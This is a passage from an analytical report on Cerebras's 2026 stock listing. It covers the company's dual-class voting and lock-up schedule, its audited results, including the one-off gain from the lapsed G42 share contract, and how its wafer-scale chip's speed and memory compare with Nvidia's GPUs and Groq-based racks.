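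The arrangement has no fixed end date. The company's charter names Feldman, Lie, Jean-Philippe Fricker and Michael James as founders. A founder's own Class B shares convert if he dies or becomes incapacitated, or six months after he is no longer an employee or a director. All remaining Class B shares convert six months after none of the four is an employee or a director. One founder on the board is enough to keep the remaining 20-vote shares from converting, and Class B holders can elect him.

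### Shares for customers and employees

Class N shares have no votes. They exist mainly for customers, especially OpenAI, whose warrant is for this class. When a customer sells a Class N share, it normally becomes a Class A share, which gives the buyer one vote.

The prospectus doesn't explain why these shares carry no votes. One likely reason is to keep foreign purchases outside the security review, which is why Cerebras moved G42 to non-voting shares in 2024. That reason doesn't apply to OpenAI, which is American, but its potential voting power may matter more. If its warrant were for Class B shares and it received all of them, OpenAI would have about 15% of the votes, more than any other shareholder had at the listing. With that much influence, OpenAI, as a customer, could press for cheaper computing at the other shareholders' expense or discourage Cerebras from serving OpenAI's rivals.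 Non-voting stock also avoids the advance notice that US antitrust law requires for large purchases of voting shares.

Some current and former employees and contractors also lost votes when the offering closed, because Cerebras converted about 10.8 million of their Class B shares into Class A. It also converted their options and stock units covering another 36.9 million shares. The prospectus's calculation of voting power excludes these conversions. Counting the conversion of the issued shares lowers Class B's portion of the votes from 99.2% to 98.8%. The converted shares themselves went from 5.8% of the votes to 0.3%, which increased the voting power of the investors and founders who kept Class B. The employees and contractors lost no money, since the classes are otherwise equal and their Class B shares would have become Class A when sold.

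### The lock-up schedule

Under a simple lock-up, all insiders can start selling on the same day, and investors often push the price down beforehand because they expect heavy selling. Cerebras spread the releases over six months and tied some of them to its results, so that insiders could not sell large amounts before the public had seen new accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Condition | Shares released, millions |
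|---|---|---|
| 14 May | First day of trading | 2.5 |
| 15 May | First day's close above 133% of the offer price | 2.5 |
| About 25 June | Second trading day after first-quarter results | 27.7 |
| August | Second trading day after second-quarter results | 36.4 |
| 19 August, 2 September and 16 September | None | 14.6 on each date |
| 30 September, 14 October and 28 October | None | 19.4 on each date |
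| 9 November at the latest | Second trading day after third-quarter results, or 180 days after the prospectus | All the rest |

The releases before the final date add up to 171.1 million shares, about five times as many as Cerebras sold in the offering. This total is an upper limit because it includes shares from options and awards, and nobody had to sell.

The first two releases were only for employees below the top executives. The second depended on a closing price above $246.05, and the stock closed well above that. Directors, executives and outside investors had to wait until after the first-quarter results, which came out on 23 June (Wheatley 2026, *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report*). The prospectus ties the large release to the second trading day after those results. Axios misread this in May, when it reported that about 30 million shares would be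 released on the second day of trading.

This difference matters for the early share price. In the stock's first six weeks, at most about 40 million shares were available to trade, including those released to employees, or less than a fifth of the company. The June release could increase that supply by 70% in one morning. Even then, US securities rules cap what directors and other insiders can sell in any three months at 1% of the Class A shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is larger. Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and Barclays could waive the lock-up early.

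The lockup schedule was generous to ordinary employees, who could sell 15% of their eligible holdings in the first two days, before their bosses could sell anything. Pau noted in *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that the shares had fallen sharply by early November. Employees who sold early therefore did much better than colleagues who held on.

### The case for and against unequal votes

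Supporters of unequal voting rights argue that they let managers pursue projects that take years to pay off, without fear that impatient shareholders will replace them or sell the company. Cerebras was a private company backed by venture capital during the years when it struggled to find customers. Public shareholders might have demanded a change of course then, but its survival under private ownership doesn't show that it needs 20-vote shares now.

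In the prospectus, Cerebras defends its takeover protections on the grounds that they would help it negotiate better terms with an unwanted bidder. Several of these protections do not depend on Class B shares. Shareholders elect only a third of the board each year, can remove directors only for cause, and need two-thirds of the votes to change the charter. These rules would still slow a hostile bidder after all Class B shares had converted, which weakens the argument that the company also needs unequal voting rights.

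The main argument against unequal votes is that people who control a company but own little of it bear only a small part of the cost of their mistakes. *Extreme Governance* (2010), by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, found that the value of US companies tended to rise with insiders' share of the profits and fall with their share of the votes. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), by Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, examined how the losses arise. As the gap between insiders' votes and ownership widened, chief executives earned more, companies made more acquisitions that destroyed value, and outside shareholders valued each dollar of the company's cash less. The finding about cash is relevant to Cerebras, which had just raised over $6 billion with few restrictions on how to spend it.

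The disadvantages of unequal votes seem to grow with time. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, found that companies with unequal votes were worth more than similar companies when they listed, but that this advantage disappeared over roughly six to nine years. In a 2018 speech, Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, presented data on 157 companies with unequal votes. At first, valuations were similar whether the unequal votes were permanent or would eventually expire. Seven or more years after listing, the companies with permanent unequal votes traded at a significant discount.

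These findings don't prove that unequal votes cause poor performance. Companies choose their own voting rules, and a founder with a popular product can insist on terms that investors would refuse from anyone else. When Gompers and his colleagues used statistical methods meant to correct for this problem, their estimates stayed about the same but became less certain. Jackson's comparison also includes few companies in its later years.

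The research suggests that Cerebras's unequal voting rights will do little harm at first and more later. In May 2026, Class B holders owned 86% of the company, so they would have borne most of the losses from their own bad decisions. The gap between their share of the votes and their share of the company will widen as the funds sell and the founders stay. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wants companies to end unequal voting rights within seven years of listing, but Cerebras's charter sets no deadline.

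Unequal voting rights can also reduce demand for a stock, because some index providers exclude or limit companies that have them, and funds that track those indexes then have no reason to buy. Cerebras lists this among its risks, though it has become less serious since 2023, when S&P Dow Jones Indices lifted a ban that had kept newly listed companies with unequal votes out of the S&P 500. The voting rules do not seem to have deterred buyers of the offering, since they stayed the same from the April filing to the final prospectus while the price rose to 48% above the top of the first range. Many of these buyers may have planned to hold the shares for only a few days or months, so the votes would have had little value to them.

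## What the audited accounts show about growth and profit

New investors were paying mostly for expected growth, so they needed to know how fast Cerebras was growing and whether it made money. Press reports described its profit in three different ways, all correct and all based on the same accounts. Bloomberg put net income for 2025 at $87.9 million. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* gave $237.8 million in its text but called the company unprofitable in its headline.

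### Revenue from 2022 to 2025

Cerebras's revenue rose about twentyfold in three years. Gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of building machines and running services, rose until 2024 and then slipped.

| Year | Revenue | Growth | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $24.6 million | | 12% |
| 2023 | $78.7 million | 220% | 33% |
| 2024 | $290.3 million | 269% | 42% |
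| 2025 | $510.0 million | 76% | 39% |

Unaudited quarterly figures show growth speeding up as Cerebras prepared to list, although the annual figures suggest a sharp slowdown in 2025. Revenue rose only from $66.6 million in the first quarter of 2024 to $81.5 million in the fourth, so most of that year's jump over 2023 had happened by March. In the last quarter of 2025 it reached $171.4 million, more than twice as much as a year earlier. A few large deliveries can produce this pattern, because Cerebras counts all the revenue from a machine at once, usually when it ships or delivers it. The rise in machine sales in 2025 came mainly from one customer, a university in Abu Dhabi.

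### Margins in hardware and cloud

Hardware revenue rose 69% in 2025 to $358.4 million, and revenue from cloud and other services rose 94% to $151.6 million. Services grew faster but had a lower gross margin, at 30% after direct costs of $106.2 million, compared with 43% for hardware after direct costs of $204.7 million. A year earlier, services had been much more profitable than hardware.

| Period | Hardware gross margin | Cloud and other services gross margin |
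|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 35% | 61% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 31% | 68% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 34% | 26% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 50% | 16% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 49% | 21% |
| 2025 | 43% | 30% |

Gross profit on services fell sharply in the spring of 2025, when their cost rose from $9.5 million to $24.6 million in one quarter while revenue from them grew by only $3.2 million. Cerebras attributes the higher costs to systems and data centers for its inference service, which it had launched in August 2024. Better hardware margins offset most of this decline in the company's overall results.

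Even 30% probably overstates the cloud business's margin. "Cloud and other services" also includes software support and maintenance for customers who own their machines, which needs little equipment and probably explains the high margins of 2024. Some of the decline may be temporary, because a new data center costs money before customers fill it. In the first quarter of 2026, services again had a higher margin than hardware, at 49% against 41%, according to The Energy Mag (2026).

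### How a loss became a profit

The table goes from gross profit to published net income, then applies the adjustments Cerebras uses for its own measure of profit. Amounts are in millions of dollars and do not always add up exactly because of rounding.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 122.7 | 199.1 |
| Operating expenses | −224.2 | −344.9 |
| **Operating loss** | **−101.4** | **−145.9** |
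| Loss or gain on share-purchase contracts | −401.3 | +363.3 |
| Interest and other income | +23.0 | +27.4 |
| Income tax | −1.9 | −7.1 |
| **Net income or loss** | **−481.6** | **+237.8** |
| Add back stock pay | +58.6 | +49.8 |
| Remove the loss or gain on the contracts | +401.3 | −363.3 |
| **Adjusted loss** | **−21.8** | **−75.7** |

The $363.3 million gain came from G42's planned purchase of Cerebras stock, the deal that had prompted the security review. In May 2024 Cerebras agreed to sell G42 about 22.9 million preferred shares at a fixed price of $14.66 each. The sale was still pending at the end of 2024, when Cerebras estimated that the shares were worth $30.56 each, $15.90 more than G42 would pay. Accounting rules required Cerebras to record the total difference, $363.3 million, as a liability and to count the increase in that liability as a loss. A similar contract with another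 investor accounts for the other $37.9 million of the 2024 charge.

G42 had not bought the shares by 15 April 2025, two weeks after Cerebras announced clearance, and the commitment lapsed. Cerebras no longer had to sell the shares cheaply, so it removed the liability and recorded the same amount as a gain. Its note on the contract doesn't explain G42's decision, which is odd because G42 gave up a paper profit of that size. Neither the gain nor the earlier loss involved any cash.

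The gain had some economic meaning, because Cerebras sold shares at $36.23 in the autumn of 2025 and its owners were better off for not having sold to G42 at $14.66. But the gain did not come from chips or computing, and it cannot recur. All of it fell in the second quarter of 2025, when Cerebras reported net income of $309.5 million despite an operating loss of $57.2 million, its largest of the two years. Cerebras made a net loss in each of the other seven quarters.

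The contract distorted the results for both years, in opposite directions. The published results improved by $719 million from 2024 to 2025, but the loss more than tripled if the contract and stock pay are excluded.

### The $87.9 million figure

Bloomberg's number is the part of the $237.8 million that belonged to common shareholders. Before the IPO, most outside investors held preferred stock, which entitled them to share in any dividends. Accounting rules therefore divide the year's profit as if the company had paid all of it out. This calculation assigned $150.0 million to the preferred holders, though they received no money, and the remaining $87.9 million to the common shareholders. Preferred holders do not share in losses, so the whole loss for 2024 was assigned to the common shareholders. The preferred stock became common stock at the IPO, so the calculation is no longer needed.

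The same method produced earnings of $1.64 a share. The offer price was 113 times that, but this price-to-earnings ratio is meaningless because Cerebras would have had no earnings without the G42 gain.

### Stock pay and the size of the loss

Cerebras leaves stock pay out of its adjusted loss because such pay uses no cash, but it still costs shareholders by reducing their share of the company. Counting stock pay and removing only the G42 gain gives a loss of $125.5 million for 2025.

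That figure is probably too low as well. Cerebras did not have to count most of its employees' restricted stock units as an expense until it listed. It granted 11.2 million of them in 2025, worth about $308 million at the time. If the IPO had happened by the end of 2025, that year's accounts would have included another $150.5 million of expense. Instead, Cerebras expected to record $370.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, for work employees had done up to the end of June. Costs will therefore jump between 2025 and 2026 partly because of when the listing happened.

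### Cash and customers' advances

Operations used $10.1 million of cash in 2025, after bringing in $452.0 million in 2024. The main reason for the swing is that customers in Abu Dhabi pay in advance. Cerebras can use the money to buy parts, and it records the payments as deposits until it delivers. Deposits grew by $640.3 million in 2024, then fell by $285.9 million in 2025, to $354.5 million, because deliveries used them up faster than new payments arrived. Lower inventories and faster collection of bills offset much of that fall.

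This makes 2024 look better than it was, and 2025 somewhat worse. Operations brought in $441.9 million in cash over the two years, but customers' deposits and other payments for undelivered goods and services rose by $502.1 million. Without that increase, operations would have used about $60 million. Advances are a cheap way to finance growth, but a customer that never places the expected order can demand back whatever Cerebras has not yet paid to suppliers.

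Operating cash flow also leaves out the cost of equipment. Cerebras spent $382.7 million on property and equipment in 2025, mainly systems for its cloud, up from $23.4 million in 2024. Operations and equipment together used $392.8 million. The $1.1 billion private round paid for this and left Cerebras with about $1.3 billion in cash and government securities at year-end, some of it restricted.

### The warning about margins

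Cerebras told investors to expect a "significantly lower" gross margin in the near term and a drop in the dollar amount of gross profit. It gave several causes, some of which should worry shareholders more than others.

Cerebras treats the warrants it gives customers as discounts and subtracts their value from revenue as the customers buy. In December 2025 it gave G42 a warrant to buy 1.9 million shares for a cent each. The warrant was worth $152.4 million, which Cerebras will deduct from revenue over a period that could last until October 2031. OpenAI's much larger warrant will also reduce reported revenue. These deductions use no cash, but they represent value that shareholders have given away.

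Another cause of lower margins is almost purely arithmetical. Cerebras will pay some data center costs for a customer and bill the customer for them, counting the amount as both revenue and cost. If a company with $100 of revenue and $40 of gross profit also pays $20 in rent and bills its customer for it, revenue rises to $120 and gross profit stays at $40, so its margin falls from 40% to 33%.

Start-up costs matter more. Cerebras expected gross profit to fall in dollars because it would spend heavily to open cloud capacity quickly. A lower margin in later results could therefore mean that the cloud was expensive to run or only that Cerebras was passing on more rent, and investors would need the separate amounts to tell which.

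### Weak controls and lighter disclosure

BDO gave the 2024 accounts a clean audit opinion, and KPMG did the same for 2025. But Cerebras disclosed "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, meaning there was a reasonable possibility that they would fail to prevent or catch a significant error in time. The company had too few people with the expertise to review accounts promptly and apply accounting rules to revenue, inventory, data center assets and employees' stock. It also had poor controls over its computer systems and did not properly separate duties, a safeguard that stops one person from both making and approving an entry.

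A clean opinion does not remove this concern. BDO said it gave no opinion on the controls, and auditors test only samples of transactions. The weaknesses were also broader in 2025. Cerebras's description of the problems during BDO's last years doesn't mention data center assets, which became a major part of the business when the company expanded its cloud. Cerebras had begun hiring accountants and adding checks, but it could not consider the problems fixed until the new controls had worked for some time.

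BDO's report on Cerebras's 2024 accounts is dated 18 September 2025, almost nine months after the year ended. If BDO first completed the audit then, Cerebras had no audited 2024 figures for an updated prospectus that summer. That would help explain why it let the old filing go out of date after the security review. KPMG replaced BDO that autumn and signed the 2025 accounts within three months of the year's end. Cerebras reported no disagreements with BDO over accounting.

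Cerebras could also disclose less than a larger company because it qualified as an "emerging growth company". Congress created this status in 2012 to make listing easier for companies with modest revenue, and the limit is now $1.235 billion a year. Market value at the offering does not count, so a company worth $40 billion could qualify. The prospectus needed only two years of audited accounts instead of the usual three. It gives revenue and gross margins for 2022 and 2023 but no full income statement for those years. Its balance sheet figures show that total losses had reached $661.6 million by the end of 2023.

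Emerging growth company status also lets Cerebras adopt some new accounting standards later than other public companies, and it exempts the company from having an auditor test its internal controls. Separate rules for newly listed companies let management wait until the second annual report, which will cover 2027, to report formally on those controls. Cerebras still marked itself as an emerging growth company on the cover of its first quarterly report after the listing (Cerebras, 2026), but its revenue is growing so fast that it may not qualify for long.

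### Accounting profit or investment in growth

Tom's Hardware called the 2025 profit misleading because it came from an accounting adjustment, not the core business. The accounts support this, most clearly in the operating loss of $145.9 million, which excludes the G42 contract without relying on adjustments the company chose.

Cerebras attributes its losses to investment in growth. After listing, it spoke of "accelerating investments in growth", according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter* (2026). In its August results, Cerebras (2026) quoted its finance chief, Bob Komin, on its progress toward delivering its contracted revenue. The sixteenfold rise in equipment spending and the $24.6 billion of contracted revenue at the end of 2025 support the company's explanation.

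The backlog does not explain the 2025 spending well, because most of the backlog came from an agreement with OpenAI signed in December 2025, after Cerebras had spent most of the year's money. Equipment purchases also explain little of the 2025 loss, because companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they use it, and depreciation that year was only $34.5 million. The operating loss grew mainly because Cerebras hired more people. Research and development costs rose by $85.1 million and sales and marketing costs by $49.7 million, while gross profit rose by $76.3 million. Research on future chips is also an investment, but its return depends on demand in general rather than on the backlog.

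It is also unclear whether Cerebras was getting closer to profit. The operating loss shrank from 35% of revenue to 29%, but excluding stock pay, it grew from 15% to 19%. Much of the cost of the new equipment was still to come. Cerebras expects data center equipment to last three to five years, so the equipment it bought in 2025 could add roughly $75 million to $130 million to annual costs once in use. Cloud and other services made a gross profit of $45.4 million in 2025, slightly less than in 2024. They would have to grow considerably to cover the annual cost of that equipment.

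## How Cerebras's chip compares with Nvidia's

Cerebras can recover the cost of its new data center equipment only if customers keep paying for speed, its main selling point. In its prospectus, Cerebras claims to deliver answers up to 15 times faster than services that run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells. Cerebras is faster, but its lead is much smaller on some models than on others. In August 2026, Nvidia also put a product based on a similar idea into full production.

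### Why memory limits speed

A language model consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights. To produce one token, a processor has to fetch the weights from memory and run the text so far through the model. It cannot start the next token until it has finished this one, so it has to fetch the weights again each time. The rate at which it can read its memory, called memory bandwidth, therefore limits how fast it can generate text.

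Arithmetic speed rarely limits a chip serving only one user, because each weight needs one multiplication and one addition. Nvidia's B200, the product Cerebras uses for comparison, reads about 8 terabytes a second from memory, or 4 trillion 16-bit weights. Those weights require 8 trillion operations, less than half a percent of the roughly 2,250 trillion the B200 can perform each second at that precision. The idle circuits still draw power. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) concludes that at this stage a watt spent on memory bandwidth produces more tokens than a watt spent on arithmetic.

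Engineers call reading a user's prompt prefill and writing the answer decode. In prefill, unlike decode, the processor has all the tokens from the start, so it can work on them together and use each weight many times per fetch. GPUs are well suited to prefill, while Cerebras has its largest advantage in decode.

GPUs store a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits on separate chips beside the processor. Static random-access memory (SRAM) is part of the processor and much faster, but it takes up more silicon per bit, so a chip of ordinary size has room for very little of it.

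### How the wafer works

A factory prints many separate chips, called dies, on a wafer, normally with no connections between them. Cerebras and its manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), add wiring across the gaps between the dies. The current Wafer-Scale Engine, the WSE-3, covers 46,225 square millimeters, compared with about 840 for the largest earlier chip. Data moving between GPUs has to leave the chip, which adds delay even on fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink (*A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems*, 2025).

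Earlier attempts to build a processor this large failed because of manufacturing defects. Every wafer has some flaws. A maker of ordinary chips can discard the few that have them, but a wafer-sized chip will always contain several. In the 1980s the computer designer Gene Amdahl gave up on the idea after concluding that it needed almost perfect manufacturing. Cerebras divides its wafer into 900,000 small cores and includes spare ones. When a test finds a bad core, the system shuts it down and sends data around it. Each core takes up about a twentieth of a square millimeter, so a flaw disables very little of the chip.

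Each core has about 49 kilobytes of SRAM beside it. The whole wafer has only 44 gigabytes, but the cores can all read their own memory at once, at a combined 21 petabytes (21,000 terabytes) a second.

### A worked example

A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each fills 140 gigabytes. It needs at least four wafers, which together hold 176 gigabytes. If each wafer stores a quarter of the model's layers, a token passes through the four in turn. Each wafer reads its 35 gigabytes in about 1.7 microseconds, so the whole model takes 6.7 microseconds, and the ceiling is 150,000 tokens a second for one user. (It would be 600,000 if all four could work on every layer at once, but they would then have to exchange results after each layer.)

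A single B200 can hold the same model in its HBM. It needs 17.5 milliseconds to read 140 gigabytes, which limits it to 57 tokens a second. The ratio of 150,000 to 57 tokens a second is the 2,625-fold bandwidth advantage that Cerebras advertises.

Neither ceiling is close to what customers get. In the prospectus's charts, Cerebras runs Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model of this size, at 2,457 tokens a second, and the fastest of four large cloud companies using GPUs runs it at 164, which is the source of the "up to 15 times" figure. The GPU service exceeds the 57-token ceiling because cloud companies can spread a model over several GPUs, each reading its own part at the same time. Eight B200s would have a ceiling of 457 tokens a second. Cloud companies can also store weights in fewer bits, or have a small model guess several tokens ahead for the large model to check in one pass.

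Cerebras, by contrast, reaches less than 2% of the speed its memory bandwidth would allow. At 2,457 tokens a second, each token takes 407 microseconds, and reading the weights should take only about 7 of them. Moving data from one wafer to the next took about 5 microseconds on this generation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026), which comes to roughly 20 for four wafers. Most of the remaining time probably goes to arithmetic and to combining results from cores at opposite ends of the wafer. The model has 80 layers, and each must wait for the one before, which leaves about 5 microseconds a layer. Memory bandwidth no longer limits Cerebras's speed, so adding more would help little unless the other steps also became faster.

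Outside researchers found a similar gap. *WaferLLM* (2025) describes software for Cerebras's wafer that generated text 38 times faster than vLLM, a widely used program for running models on GPUs. The software ran models of 8 billion and 13 billion weights in full, but only some of the layers of 70-billion-weight models, so the researchers did not test how several wafers work together. The wafer runs complete models more slowly than its raw speed would allow, which the paper attributes to the limits of Cerebras's software and hardware and to the design of the models. WaferLLM's code for multiplying a matrix by a vector, the main operation in decode, ran four to eight times faster than Cerebras's own optimized version. Cerebras may therefore be able to make its current chip much faster with better software.

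### How fair Cerebras's comparisons are

Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures the speed of AI services, supplied the GPU figures in the prospectus, but Cerebras measured its own speeds. Both sets date from 14 April 2026, and the comparisons between cloud companies used prompts of 10,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis wrote in August 2024 that Cerebras's service was the fastest it had tested, which independently supports Cerebras's lead but does not confirm the exact ratios of April 2026.

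Cerebras's speed advantage depends more on the model tested than on who did the measuring. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, Cerebras reached 1,735 tokens a second. The four large cloud companies in the chart ranged from 241 to 458, so Cerebras was less than four times as fast as the fastest of them. Another chart covers five models and includes at least one GPU result of 795 tokens a second or more. On that model, Cerebras was at most about 2.2 times as fast.

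The difference arises because Llama 3.3 70B uses all its weights for every token, while GPT-OSS-120B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion. A GPU running GPT-OSS-120B therefore reads far less data per token, and its slower memory matters less. Many newer large models also use this design, so an advantage measured on a Llama model from 2024 does not reliably predict what customers will see on them.

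Cerebras also advertises 250 times more on-chip memory than a B200. This is correct but leaves out the B200's HBM, which holds about 180 gigabytes, four times as much as a wafer. The claim that the wafer is 58 times larger is based on only one of the two chips in a B200 package. The wafer is about 29 times larger than the whole package, which is the basis for the memory claims.

### Many users at once

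GPUs compare better when they serve many users at once. A GPU can fetch a weight once and apply it for every user, so its total output rises with little extra reading. By the figures above, a B200 could serve about 280 users before arithmetic became the limit. The wafer can do far less arithmetic for each byte it reads, so it would reach that limit at about six users.

Beyond that point, total output depends on arithmetic speed, where the wafer has no special advantage for its size. Cerebras gives its peak speed as 125,000 trillion operations a second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this figure assumes sparse data, in which many of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip, and that Cerebras has given no figure for ordinary data. Nvidia's sparse figure for the B200 is 4,500 trillion. If the two companies count sparsity in the same way, the wafer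 has about 28 times the B200's peak speed on 29 times the silicon.

Memory capacity also limits how many users each system can serve at once. The processor stores a record of each user's text to avoid processing the text again for every new token. For Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits, a 10,000-token conversation takes up about 3.3 gigabytes. Four wafers have 36 gigabytes left after loading the model, enough for about 11 conversations of that length. One B200 has about 40 gigabytes left, enough for 12. The wafers would serve each user many times faster, but they use more than a hundred times as much silicon.

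GPU operators have to choose between speed and volume too. On Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs, total output per watt can drop sharply as the operator raises the speed for each user, according to ServeTheHome (2026). Cerebras therefore competes best where a limited number of users want very fast answers, and worst where a service needs to produce as many tokens as possible at a moderate speed.

### Very large models

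Cerebras can run a large model by adding wafers until all the weights fit, or by keeping the weights in a separate memory unit and streaming them onto a wafer as needed. Streaming suits training better than answering users quickly. *MLSYSIM* (2026) estimates that with streaming, one user of a model with 180 billion weights would wait 300 milliseconds for each token, compared with 21.5 milliseconds on five of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs. The estimate assumes a streaming rate of 1.2 terabytes a second, because Cerebras has not published one.

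The same paper estimates that one wafer serving about 41,700 users at once could produce 139,000 tokens a second in total, and that matching it would take some 15,000 H100s. This comparison is unfair to Nvidia because it assumes that each group of five GPUs serves only one user. Each of the wafer's users would also get about three tokens a second, and the wafer would have about one megabyte of memory left for each, enough for only a few tokens of conversation.

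Spreading a large model across more wafers keeps the speed but requires many machines. Burke (2026), in *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, calculates that a model with 2 trillion weights would need 23 wafers. That figure assumes 4 bits per weight and leaves almost no memory for users' conversations. At 16 bits per weight, the model would need 91 wafers.

On-chip memory has grown slowly. Cerebras's first wafer, shown in 2019, had 18 gigabytes, its second had 40 and the WSE-3 has 44. The faster version of the WSE-3 that Cerebras announced in August 2026 still has 44 gigabytes, according to *Cerebras представила ИИ-стойки CS-4 с тремя разогнанными царь-ускорителями WSE-3 Turbo* (ServerNews, 2026). Cerebras already uses the entire wafer, so it cannot add memory by making the chip larger. If the best models keep growing, each will need more wafers.

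### Cost per token

Cost is much harder to establish than speed because it depends on the price of a machine and how many people it can serve at the advertised speed, and the charts in the prospectus show neither. Cerebras argues that its machines save power, a large part of running costs, because data travels shorter distances. *WaferLLM* supports this only in part, since it measured 1.7 times as many tokens for the same energy, a small gain compared with the 38-fold gain in speed.

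In its risk factors, Cerebras calls its product "a premium solution" and says rivals' products may cost less "by certain measures". The 30% gross margin on cloud and other services in 2025 suggests that customers paid more than the service's direct cost, though that figure includes support contracts. The margin does not show whether customers could have bought the same number of tokens for less elsewhere, but for most models they probably could have.

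### Nvidia's purchase of Groq's technology

In December 2025, Nvidia responded to the demand for fast decode with a deal for the technology of Groq, a start-up whose chips also keep the weights in SRAM. Groq described the deal as a non-exclusive license. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia with other staff, while Groq remained independent under a new chief executive.

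Groq did not disclose the price, and CNBC reported the deal as an acquisition, according to The American Bazaar. Analysts commonly value the deal at $20 billion, as Burke does. Nvidia's annual report gives a lower total of $17 billion, with $13.0 billion at closing and $4.0 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The $3 billion difference may be pay for the employees who moved, which companies often account for separately.

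Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of the price as goodwill, the part of a purchase that a buyer cannot assign to specific assets, and only $2.5 billion as technology. It was paying mostly for a team and what that team might build. The price could encourage Cerebras's investors, because the market leader had paid about $17 billion for a smaller-scale version of the same idea when Cerebras's last funding round had valued Cerebras at $8.1 billion. Burke reports that Feldman told the Wall Street Journal that Nvidia had not wanted to lose OpenAI's fast inference business and that Cerebras took it. Feldman is not a neutral judge of Nvidia's motives, but the timing makes it plausible that Nvidia was somewhat concerned about fast inference.

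### Nvidia's new systems

In late August 2026 Nvidia announced that the first product of the deal, the Groq 3 LPX, was in full production. Each rack contains 256 small chips, each with 500 megabytes of SRAM that it can read at 150 terabytes a second. A rack therefore has nearly three times the memory of one Cerebras wafer and 1.8 times the bandwidth. The rack works alongside Rubin GPUs, which handle the prompt. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at 22 terabytes a second, according to 3DTested (2026).

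The table counts how many units it takes just to store a model's weights, with no allowance for users' conversations.

| Unit | Memory for weights | Bandwidth, terabytes a second | Units for 70 billion weights at 16 bits | Units for 2 trillion weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 package | 180 GB | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 22 | 1 | 4 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 wafer | 44 GB | 21,000 | 4 | 23 |
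| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX rack | 128 GB | 38,400 | 2 | 8 |

Cerebras's wafer has about 950 times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, down from 2,625 times in the earlier comparison, and a single LPX rack has more bandwidth than a wafer. Cerebras still has an advantage in how the parts connect. Burke notes that the 2-trillion-weight model would need about 2,000 Groq chips, so data would have to move between chips far more often than with 23 wafers.

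Nvidia's speed claims need the same caution as Cerebras's. Artificial Analysis measured the LPX at 3,400 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with 100,000 tokens of context. Nvidia says this is four times faster than the nearest alternative. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that Nvidia's result came from a private test service before release, while the competing figures came from live public services. A service with no other customers can devote all its hardware to the test. The model and prompt length also differ from those in Cerebras's charts, so comparing Nvidia's 3,400 with Cerebras's 2,457 doesn't show which company is faster.

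Cerebras has not stood still either. For its next system, the CS-4, Cerebras claims up to 30 times the speed of GPUs.

Nvidia can also wait longer for a product to succeed. It reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion that summer, or about as much every 12 hours as Cerebras took in during all of 2025. Most AI developers already write software for Nvidia's GPUs, and Burke puts the company's share of the data center GPU market at 94% in early 2025. Nebius, the first cloud company to adopt the LPX, plans to offer it through the interface its customers already use, so they could try faster decoding without changing suppliers.

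### Other rivals and the division of labor

AMD, Google and Amazon mostly compete with Nvidia on price and supply rather than on the very high speeds that Cerebras offers. Some of them have become Cerebras's partners. Under a preliminary agreement with Amazon, its Trainium3 chips would handle prefill and Cerebras's machines would handle decode. Cerebras expects the combination to produce five times as many tokens from the same amount of hardware. If so, much of its wafers' capacity is currently used for work that cheaper chips could do. Nvidia similarly divides the work between GPUs and Groq chips.

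This division could help Cerebras by freeing its machines for decode, the work they do best. But it would also let a cloud company later buy decode from another supplier, and Cerebras would depend on partners that design their own chips.

Researchers are still working on alternatives. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* describes a design that places SRAM in front of HBM and a large pool of cheaper memory, so that many models stay quickly accessible. In *Ouroboros*, Han and Zhang (2026) propose a wafer that computes inside its SRAM to save the energy used to move data. This is still a research proposal, but it suggests Cerebras may not always be the only company making processors from whole wafers.

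### Dependence on TSMC

TSMC makes every Cerebras wafer. The two companies developed the process together, and Cerebras warns that moving to another factory would require new manufacturing methods and could take a long time. Cerebras has no long-term supply agreement and buys by individual purchase order, so TSMC could raise prices or cut deliveries at short notice. TSMC's location in Taiwan adds the risk of earthquakes and of conflict with China.

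Many chip designers depend on TSMC, but Cerebras has less bargaining power than most because it competes for capacity with much larger customers, including some of its rivals. According to Burke, TSMC is also converting factory lines from the 5-nanometer process that Cerebras uses to a 3-nanometer one, partly to supply Nvidia. Cerebras would then either face a shortage of 5-nanometer capacity just as it needed more wafers or have to redesign its chip for the 3-nanometer process. However, its wafers do not need HBM, so it does not depend on the few companies that make it.

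### What speed is worth to customers

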